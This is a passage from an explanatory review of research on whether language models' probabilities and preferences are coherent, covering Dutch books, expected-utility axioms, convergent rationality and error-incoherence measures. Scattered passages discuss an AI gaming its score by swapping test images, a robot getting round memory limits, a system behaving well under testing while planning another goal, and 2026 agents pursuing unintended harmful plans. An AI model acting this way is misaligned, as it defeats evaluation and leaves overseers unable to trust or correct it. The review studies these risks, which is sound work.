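Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Wen found that giving language models specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices substantially less consistent with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A coherence score for one role is therefore poor evidence about another. The specialists may have had conflicting preferences, or the models' choices may have become more variable. Repeating identical questions in the same role would help show which.

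Andrews proposes holding the role fixed while varying the wording. The experimenter writes the formal problem first, describes it in several ways, and counts conflicts between the model's answers to those descriptions as violations. The order of the options should vary too. Suppose a model always picks the first option. Asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it chooses A, B and C, which is a cycle. If the experimenter reverses the order within each question, it chooses B, C and A, which is the opposite cycle. Averaged over both orders, it chooses each option in a pair half the time.

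An agent with no preference between two options may reasonably take the first one offered, as a person might when a waiter offers tea or coffee. To test whether order also overrides a model's preferences, an experimenter can offer it $10 first and $11 second. If the model takes the $10, it has acted against any preference it has for more money.

Some changes of wording also change the choice. "Which job would you take?" and "Which job should your client take?" may have different right answers, because the client may care more about holidays. But anyone can explain away a conflict between answers by redescribing the options, as with Sen's polite guest, so the experimenter should decide which wordings describe the same choice before seeing the model's answers.

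## What tests of language models have found

The most coherent language models of October 2026 each give probabilities that are consistent with one another to within about two percentage points on average, even when a fresh copy of the model answers each question. Other current models do much worse, and the same model can be almost perfectly coherent on some questions and clearly incoherent on others. Tests of how models make choices give similarly mixed results, though they mostly cover older models.

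### Probabilities that should add up

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability. If a newspaper is either careful or careless, your credence that its story is true should satisfy

P(true) = P(careful) × P(true if careful) + P(careless) × P(true if careless).

In one of his questions, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model reads how often each kind of source is right and how each source has done in the past. Fresh copies then estimate the five probabilities in the formula. The correct values for one newspaper are

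0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374.

A model can be coherent without getting these numbers right, as long as its direct answer matches the one its other four answers imply.

Potash measured the gap between the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 per cent. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probabilities are near 50 per cent.

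He also asked some questions in three different wordings. If the gap is 0.3 for every wording, the model's judgements conflict. If the gaps are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the judgements are only unstable, and averaging the answers would help.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
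| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The second column gives extra weight to large gaps and covers fewer questions, so models are best compared within a column. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from instability and Gemini's mostly from real conflict. The estimates in the second column are rough, and the true figure for Opus could be as high as 0.14.

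All seven models were nearly coherent on simple questions that stated every number. They did worst when the text used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several linked statements. On these questions, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, or 15 to 19 percentage points near even odds.

A model can also get every part of a calculation right but the final answer wrong. In one question about 300 batteries from two production lines, DeepSeek had to give the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly whichever line it came from. DeepSeek gave the correct figures for each line, which imply 0.605, but its direct answer was 0.6735. That is the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better line.

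Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Answers with a gap above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with a gap below 0.1. This is partly inevitable, because if two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one is wrong. A gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers conflicted, the one implied by the model's other estimates was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku and DeepSeek.

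### Betting against forecasts

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated how much money a bookmaker could take from 15 models that forecast share prices. From a company's last 60 daily returns, each model estimated the chance that the next return would fall in a given range. The four ranges can be combined into 14 events, and a fresh copy of the model answered each question.

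In one case, a model gave a 40 per cent chance that a share price would fall slightly, a 38.33 per cent chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67 per cent chance that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33 per cent. A bookmaker trading at these probabilities could buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events, sell a third of a ticket on the combination, and make 1.1 cents per dollar of total stake, whatever the share price does.

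On average, the bookmaker could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar against the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. By the same measure, the agent with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain loses 10 cents.

The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence explains part of this, because for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a smaller squared error whatever happens. For a model that loses 20 cents, the difference is at least 0.003 per question, about 15 per cent of the range in accuracy across the 15 models. The rest of the correlation suggests that whatever makes a model coherent also tends to make it accurate. But some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training,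 which would have improved their accuracy.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B:

- When one copy of the model answered all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared. It can evidently make its forecasts agree when it sees all the questions, but doesn't consider the related ones when it sees only one.
- Telling the model how many past returns fell in each range made it more coherent. Telling it to count them for itself made it much less coherent.
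- Most irrelevant remarks made it less coherent, and some increased the bookmaker's profit about tenfold. One of the worst was a user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". A remark like this could cause conflicts by raising the model's estimates for both an event and its opposite.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were the same all five times.

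Neither Potash nor Andrews and Sarkar gave their questions to people, so their results don't show whether the models are more coherent than people are.

### Older and simpler checks

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes three basic tests of coherence. A model should give an event the same probability however we describe it. It should not give a narrow event, such as heavy rain, a higher probability than a wider one that includes it, such as rain. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should sum to 1.

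Most current models pass the last of these tests. In Potash's experiment, the probabilities that a model gave to a full set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Earlier models did worse. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini failed on 43 per cent of pairs that matched a news question with its negation, and on 27 per cent of pairs that matched a question with its paraphrase.

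Paleka and colleagues measured each conflict by the largest improvement in accuracy that replacing the forecasts would guarantee. They also used such replacements to repair the forecasts. Four rounds of repairs based on negations reduced failures on negations from 43 to 9 per cent, and failures on rewordings from 27 to 17 per cent. According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate, and that even models with extended reasoning had substantial conflicts.

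Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models depart from the rules of probability in some of the same ways as people. When people judge the same event repeatedly, their answers vary most if the average is near the middle of the scale and least if it is near 0 or 1. The models' answers followed the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a theory of human judgement may explain both. On this theory, we estimate a probability by imagining a few cases, and because a few cases are weak evidence, we move our estimate towards 50 per cent. Suppose the chance of rain is 40 per cent, split equally between cold rain and warm rain. If we imagine eight cases, then add one success and one failure to the count, our average estimate is 42 per cent for rain but 26 per cent for each kind. The estimates for the two kinds then sum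 to 52 per cent.

Some newer models don't share this tendency. On Potash's linked claims, Haiku's direct estimate for the combination tended to be higher than its other answers implied, as the theory predicts, but Gemini's tended to be lower.

### Learning from evidence

A coherent agent should also use Bayes' rule to update its credences when it learns something. According to Andrews, Qiu and colleagues found in 2026 that language models failed to apply the rule correctly.

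Potash's newspaper question is a partial check on more recent models. In it, 65 per cent of the sources are careful, but a newspaper with this one's record has only a 25.8 per cent chance of being careful. Calculating that chance requires Bayes' rule. All seven models were almost exactly right on questions of this kind when the text stated every rate. They made larger errors when the text described the rates in words, though some of these errors may come from how they turned "usually" into a number. So current models can apply Bayes' rule when a problem gives the numbers, but this doesn't show that they respond correctly to ordinary evidence.

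Researchers can test updating even when nobody knows the right answer. Your credence today should equal the average of the credences you expect to have after seeing new evidence. For example, if you are sure that tomorrow's forecast will leave you 70 per cent confident of rain, you should be 70 per cent confident now. According to Andrews, Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that language models' predictions violate a condition of this kind.

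### Choosing without thinking

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models in June 2026 on choices between investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The difference between two tokens' scores determines the odds that the model picks one over the other, by the same formula that describes the tea drinker's choices. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities. They could read the scores directly for seven models, but mostly had to estimate them from repeated choices for the other five.

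| Model | Same odds for identical options | Prefers better option | Transitive | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |

The models almost always ranked the investments consistently, and they always favoured one that had both a higher return and less risk. But when the two options were identical, most models nearly always chose the same letter. Adding a third investment that was worse than both also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.5 in the last column means the odds changed by a factor of three, for example from picking the first investment 60 per cent of the time to picking it 82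 per cent of the time.

The tests in the middle columns are easier to pass because they check only which option a model favours, while those in the outer columns measure how strongly the model favours it. Buchanan and Foster also showed each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, which removes any preference for the first or second position before they test for transitivity. They consider that preference harmless because it decides the choice only when the options are identical or nearly identical. That seems right for a single investment, but a trader who controls the order could still take a little from the model each time he offers a close choice.

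A model that barely distinguishes between options can also score well in the outer columns. One that chose at random would score 1 in both. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best scores in these columns, but its choices depend less on the investments than any other model's do. If one investment is better by a percentage point of return, after allowing for risk, the odds that Llama chooses it rise by only 4 per cent, while the odds that Gemma 4 chooses it more than quadruple. Llama's high scores are therefore poor evidence that its preferences are more stable than Gemma's.

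Coherent models can still have different preferences. All 12 models were risk-averse, but some were nearly four times as risk-averse as others. The estimates imply that, given a choice between a 6 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 10 per cent return with a standard deviation of 25, Ministral 3 would choose the first and Qwen 3 (8B) the second.

### The four axioms, with and without reasoning

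Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: the model chose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then chose again with the order reversed. It failed if its choice changed or if it called the options incomparable.
- Transitivity: it compared three options in pairs. In one set, it could tell a lie that saves a life, stay silent and let someone die, or tell the truth with the same result.
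- Continuity: it chose between $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. It should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- Independence: it chose between two options, and then between gambles that gave each the same chance of being replaced by a third.

Models that reasoned before they answered complied more often than models that did not. Similarly, when choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched sharply to the gamble once it was worth more on average. Without reasoning, models' choices often hardly depended on the gamble's value.

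However, the tests of continuity and independence told the models to maximise their monetary gain. In one independence question, both gambles paid $10 a third of the time, and otherwise one paid $30 and the other $20, so choosing correctly required only comparing $30 with $20. These two tests show that reasoning helps a model pursue a goal someone has given it, not that the model has coherent preferences of its own. The other two tests left the goal open, but one of them, the completeness test, counted a model as failing if it found two options incomparable. Many philosophers would not call that irrational.

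In Potash's tests, by contrast, more reasoning did not bring more coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 reasoned the least, using 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. A model's answers were also no more coherent for wordings of a question that it reasoned about for longer. These results are compatible with those of Tak and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning, because all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent.

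### Comparisons with people

Tak and colleagues also tested the models with classic experiments on human choice. In one, the model could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, or from an urn with unknown numbers of each. People tend to prefer the known urn, but most of the models chose it almost every time. That could be coherent if they expected the other urn to contain fewer red balls than black. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to offer a bet on black.

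One model chose between the urns mostly according to the order in which they appeared. Because the order was random, it chose each urn about half the time and so seemed to have no preference between them.

People usually ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug. Every model that Tak and colleagues tested showed the opposite bias, setting lower selling prices than buying prices on average. The human bias makes people miss worthwhile trades, but a trader can profit from the models' bias. If a model would sell a mug for $5 and buy it for $6, the trader can make a dollar each time he buys the mug and sells it back.

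Andrews describes 2025 work in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper deliberately constructed Dutch books against language models' probabilities and money pumps against their preferences.

None of these studies of choice tested a reasoning model released in 2026. Tak and colleagues used small models from 2025 or earlier, and Buchanan and Foster included some newer models but didn't let them reason. We therefore know much more about how coherent the newest models' probabilities are than about how coherent their preferences are.

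### Acting on stated probabilities

A model may state coherent probabilities and then act as if it had different ones. Suppose you tell it to pack an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, and it estimates 40 per cent when you ask but doesn't pack one. Either it hasn't followed your rule or it isn't basing its choice on the estimate it gave you.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with how they act under different instructions. Of its three example models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting as its stated probabilities and instructions required. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, which are less capable, were further off. Their actions still varied in a regular way, as if they had degrees of belief, but those degrees of belief didn't match the probabilities they stated. For such models, stated probabilities are a useful sign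 of which events they consider more likely, but a poor guide to the exact odds at which they will act.

A Dutch book against a model's stated probabilities doesn't show that the model would buy the tickets. A model that states coherent probabilities, such as 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, might still buy tickets on both outcomes at 60 cents each. An experimenter has to offer the model the bets to find out whether a bookmaker could take its money.

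### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

A test can detect only conflicts between answers to the questions it asks. Andrews and Sarkar compared question sets of equal size, some of which included an event and all the smaller events that make it up. Including one such complete group increased the bookmaker's profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.1 cents per dollar for questions about two companies, and by 0.2 cents for questions about two days. The model's average loss on the original 14 questions was only 0.2 cents.

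In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. It got one of the best scores on record. According to Andrews, its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

Chen and colleagues checked that their test was hard enough for their purposes, but a model can pass it with a simple rule. If Mira always spent half her money on apples and half on pears, she would score exactly 1 at any prices, without thinking about which fruit she wanted more. Andrews notes that the test used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. With two goods, any longer cycle of purchases includes two that conflict directly, so the test could not find a cycle in which no two purchases conflict directly. None of the 2026 studies above repeated the test with a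 newer model or with more goods.

Memorization can also make a model look coherent. Training data probably includes many explanations of the Linda problem, so a model may answer that problem correctly but still make the error it tests for when the story is unfamiliar. Potash replaced the names in his linked claims with invented ones for this reason.

A model that remembered how a share price moved on a given day could give probability 1 to what happened and 0 to everything else, which would make its forecasts perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar therefore chose days after the release of GPT-OSS-120B. They also asked about returns two, five and ten years later, which no model could have seen. For these longer periods, the bookmaker's guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the profit for next-day returns.

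## Whether capability or training makes systems more coherent

Most current language models give an event and its opposite probabilities that sum to almost exactly 1, which models from 2024 often failed to do. The newer models are also far more capable, and some researchers expect that any system that becomes capable enough will also become coherent. If they are right, we can predict what very advanced systems will do by treating those systems as ideal agents. Otherwise, a system's coherence will depend on how its developers train it.

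### Convergent rationality

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) named the idea that learning systems become more rational as they become more capable. He uses "rational" mainly to mean using whatever means are available to achieve a goal.

Suppose a program learns to label photographs, and its score is the share it gets right. Some photographs are too blurred to label, so it can't score above 95 per cent. If it could swap the test photographs for clear pictures of cats, it could score 100 per cent, and an ideal agent that cared only about its score would do so. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the opportunity. Under the strong version of convergent rationality, they would start to if they had enough capacity and were trained hard enough.

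One argument that systems will become more coherent is that agents will repair their own faults. A commenter on Krueger's post imagines an agent whose designers made it certain that 51 is prime, although 51 is 3 × 17. The agent can never change its mind. But if it designs a successor, it has no reason to build in the same certainty, because it assumes that any good reasoner will discover that 51 is prime. The successor can then learn that 51 is not prime.

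This works because the agent has one fault and otherwise reasons perfectly. An agent with many faults may not recognise an improvement. Krueger suspects that self-improvement has limits, and compares it to counting, where you can keep adding one forever without reaching infinity.

A second argument is that coherent agents will win any competition because others can exploit incoherent ones. Krueger thinks this argument is weak because communication and computation have physical limits, and because people succeed despite seeming highly irrational. He finds it more convincing that the simplest way for a network to do a complicated task may be to contain a process that itself pursues goals.

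Designers can also limit an agent's rationality on purpose, for instance by making it care only about the next few seconds, but such limits may not last. Krueger and a commenter both recall a simulated robot without lasting memory that learned to store information in its surroundings or in the position of its arms, though neither could find the source. Krueger suspects that the strong version of convergent rationality is wrong, but this doesn't reassure him much, because a system could have many biases and still outcompete people.

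Another commenter expects people to build agents that pursue goals because such agents are useful. So even if capable systems turn out to be coherent, that may be because developers trained them to be.

### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences of more capable language models are more coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B", presenting each pair in both orders and combining the answers.

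They explained the choices with a random utility model like the tea drinker's, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise. If μ(x) is the average utility of outcome x and σ²(x) is its variance, the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model then chooses the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time.

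More capable models came closer to the ideal in several ways:

- The fitted utilities were better at predicting choices that the researchers had held back.
- Among three outcomes picked at random, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time. Random choices would form one 25 per cent of the time.
- The utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its results.
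- When an open question asked which painting to save from a fire, or something similar, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the models' answers are not arbitrary, because each question was separate and a model could not avoid a cycle by rereading its earlier choices. The evidence that capability caused the improvement is weaker, because the 23 models differ in their training as well as their size. Mazeika and colleagues also count decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent indifferent between two options satisfies completeness too.

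### When one option improves

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They think coherent preferences should also extend to new cases. Suppose a model would rather its city had a river clean enough for fish than a new concert hall. It should also choose a drinkable river over the hall. If it chooses the hall instead, but prefers the drinkable river to one clean enough only for fish, its preferences form a cycle.

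They took 100 of the original outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. They kept only the sets that another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably put in the right order. Each model they tested then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passes for a given alternative if its chance of choosing the outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

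On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the time. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. Size made no consistent difference, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the larger standard model. Developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

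When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. Knowing which version a model was offered also made it much easier to predict whether the model would choose it over an alternative. So models respond to improvements, but not reliably at every step.

The test is harsh because a model fails if a single answer in 20 goes the wrong way between one version and the next. But it is also lenient, because a model passes if it makes the same choice for all seven versions, so it can score well by ignoring the differences between them. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little as the outcomes improved and showed a clear trend less often than any other model's. Choosing this consistently is reasonable if an alternative is far better or worse than all seven versions, but it makes the score weaker evidence of coherence.

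A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for the finished model without reasoning. This gap may not show that further training creates coherence. Ajayi and colleagues scored the earlier version from the exact probabilities it gave each answer, so even a tiny dip could count as a failure. A curve that moved in only one direction fitted both versions' choices about equally well.

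The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found is compatible with these failures. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will rarely include two versions of the same thing, so a model can rank very different outcomes consistently but still make mistakes about small improvements. Ajayi and colleagues' results still count against the claim that greater capability reliably brings greater coherence.

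Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89 per cent of the time on life and species but only 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would explain why reasoning helped least on the most disputed subjects.

### Consistent and variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task. They divided its error into two parts:

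error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time. A score of 1 means its answers are right on average, so all its error comes from variation. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula, though other versions gave similar results.

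They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

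As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy general knowledge questions but held steady or rose on the hardest ones. Larger models made fewer errors on both.

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. For example, if a larger network cut squared bias from 0.8 to 0.08 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, its total error would fall from 1 to 0.18, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.2 to 0.56.

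The paper also cites a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent something seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. This is weak evidence, since a thermostat may seem more coherent than a company just because it has only one purpose.

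In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that systems may still steadily pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them for.

### What a high score means

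The word "incoherence" is misleading here, as a simple case shows. Suppose a question has two options, and a model picks the right one with probability p. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model's average answer is p, so

bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), and error = 1 − p.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the model's success rate. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9, and one right 10 per cent of the time scores 0.1. A model that always gives the wrong answer scores 0, which makes it perfectly coherent by this measure.

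Critics complained that this has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherent reasoning. Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word had caused confusion and revised their wording to clarify that they measured only the make-up of a model's errors.

With more options, the measure also depends on how the wrong answers vary. If a model is right 10 per cent of the time on a four-option question and otherwise always picks the same wrong answer, it scores 0.1. If it instead divides its wrong answers equally among the other three options, it scores 0.4.

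The measure is useful for deciding whether to ask a model again. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. On a two-option question, averaging nine answers cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.02 for the model that is right 90 per cent of the time, but only from 0.9 to 0.82 for the model that is right 10 per cent of the time. However, an agent often can't try again after it has deleted a file or sent a payment.

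### The critics' other objections

The main result, that error-incoherence rises on harder questions, is a real finding, because the two-option case shows that more mistakes can lower error-incoherence. One critic had thought the result was obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. Another critic doubted that we can learn anything about the models from longer reasoning. On some questions, a short argument may support only one option while longer arguments can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

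Critics also objected that the paper emphasised the cases in which error-incoherence rose with model size, although it fell or stayed the same in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that he concluded only that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce error-incoherence, a claim the results support.

The experiment with the curved surface drew a different objection: a small network misses the lowest point because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it is pursuing a different goal, so its bias is little evidence about whether a powerful system would pursue the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do. That may be true of the total error, but the objection is that bias can have more than one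 cause, and more accurate measurements of bias won't distinguish between them.

Another worry is that an AI system might behave well during testing while planning to pursue a different goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would consistently produce an outcome we don't want, which the measure would count as bias. But the measure would detect this bias only if the test gave the system an opportunity to reveal its goal.

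Finally, critics pointed out that developers are working hard to build systems that pursue goals reliably. Sohl-Dickstein replied that developers are trying to reduce the total error, not to change what share of it comes from bias rather than variance. He also argued that a system that makes few errors, nearly all of them from variance, is safer because its copies are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal.

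### Different kinds of consistency

The results of Mazeika and colleagues are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's answers were consistent with each other across different questions that had no right answers. Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model's errors varied when it answered the same question more than once.

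A system can do well on either test and badly on the other. The professor with cyclic preferences among her three contracts could make the same choices every day, with no variance. A model could rank all 500 outcomes perfectly and still make different mistakes each time it tried to repair a program.

The findings about reasoning are compatible too. Ajayi and colleagues mostly found that models were more coherent when they reasoned than when they didn't, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning by models that always reasoned.

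By 2026, agents were completing much longer tasks than the models of mid-2025 could. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step, it finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. To finish the longer task half the time, it must cut that chance to about 0.14 per cent by making fewer mistakes or correcting more of them. Success on longer tasks therefore shows that agents have become more reliable, but not what share of their remaining errors is variable. If an agent's success rate on an all-or-nothing task rises from 10 to 50 per cent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

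In some incidents in 2026, agents spent many steps pursuing ends nobody had intended. A high error-incoherence doesn't rule out such behaviour, because the measure compares separate attempts, not the steps within one attempt. Suppose an agent does what we want in 99 attempts out of 100, but in the other it spends hundreds of steps carrying out a harmful plan. If we score each attempt as a success or a failure, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.99, even though its one failure didn't resemble an accident.

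### Training for coherence

Developers could also train models to be coherent instead of waiting for greater capability to make them so. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training for conflicts among its answers. The penalty could be the largest loss a bookmaker could guarantee the model would suffer if it bet at its stated probabilities, or how far its purchases fall short of a perfect score on an efficiency index. A third penalty would apply to bets like Leo's, which no single set of beliefs can explain.

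Nobody has to supply the right answers, so a developer can generate as many questions as she likes and have a second model search for those that expose conflicts. Andrews also wants a penalty that changes smoothly as the model's answers change. The money pump index can jump after a small change in what a model buys, which makes it less suitable for training.

Andrews doesn't report training a model with these penalties, but he describes several related results:

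- Betz and Richardson found in 2023 that language models trained on artificial data became more coherent when they trained on their own output.
- Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule, and the models also improved on new tasks.
- Kim and colleagues reduced conflicts between models' present and expected future predictions by training them to be consistent.
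- Chandak and colleagues rewarded models for accurate forecasts, and the forecasts became more coherent even though the training did not target coherence.

Coherence can improve through training as well as through any general growth in capability. Chandak and colleagues' result suggests that training a model for accuracy may also make it somewhat more coherent. Training only for coherence is riskier, because a model can avoid penalties for incoherence without learning anything useful, for instance by forecasting a 50 per cent chance of rain every day.

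A coherent model can also have bad goals. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from their fitted utilities that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. If we trained such a model only to make its choices fit together, it might keep that preference and apply it more consistently. Or suppose a model recommends a harmful treatment in six conversations out of ten and a safe one in the other four. The smallest change that would make its advice consistent is to recommend the harmful treatment every time.

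Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's values by training it to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training had not covered. But because the citizens were simulated, the model may have learned values that a real assembly would reject.
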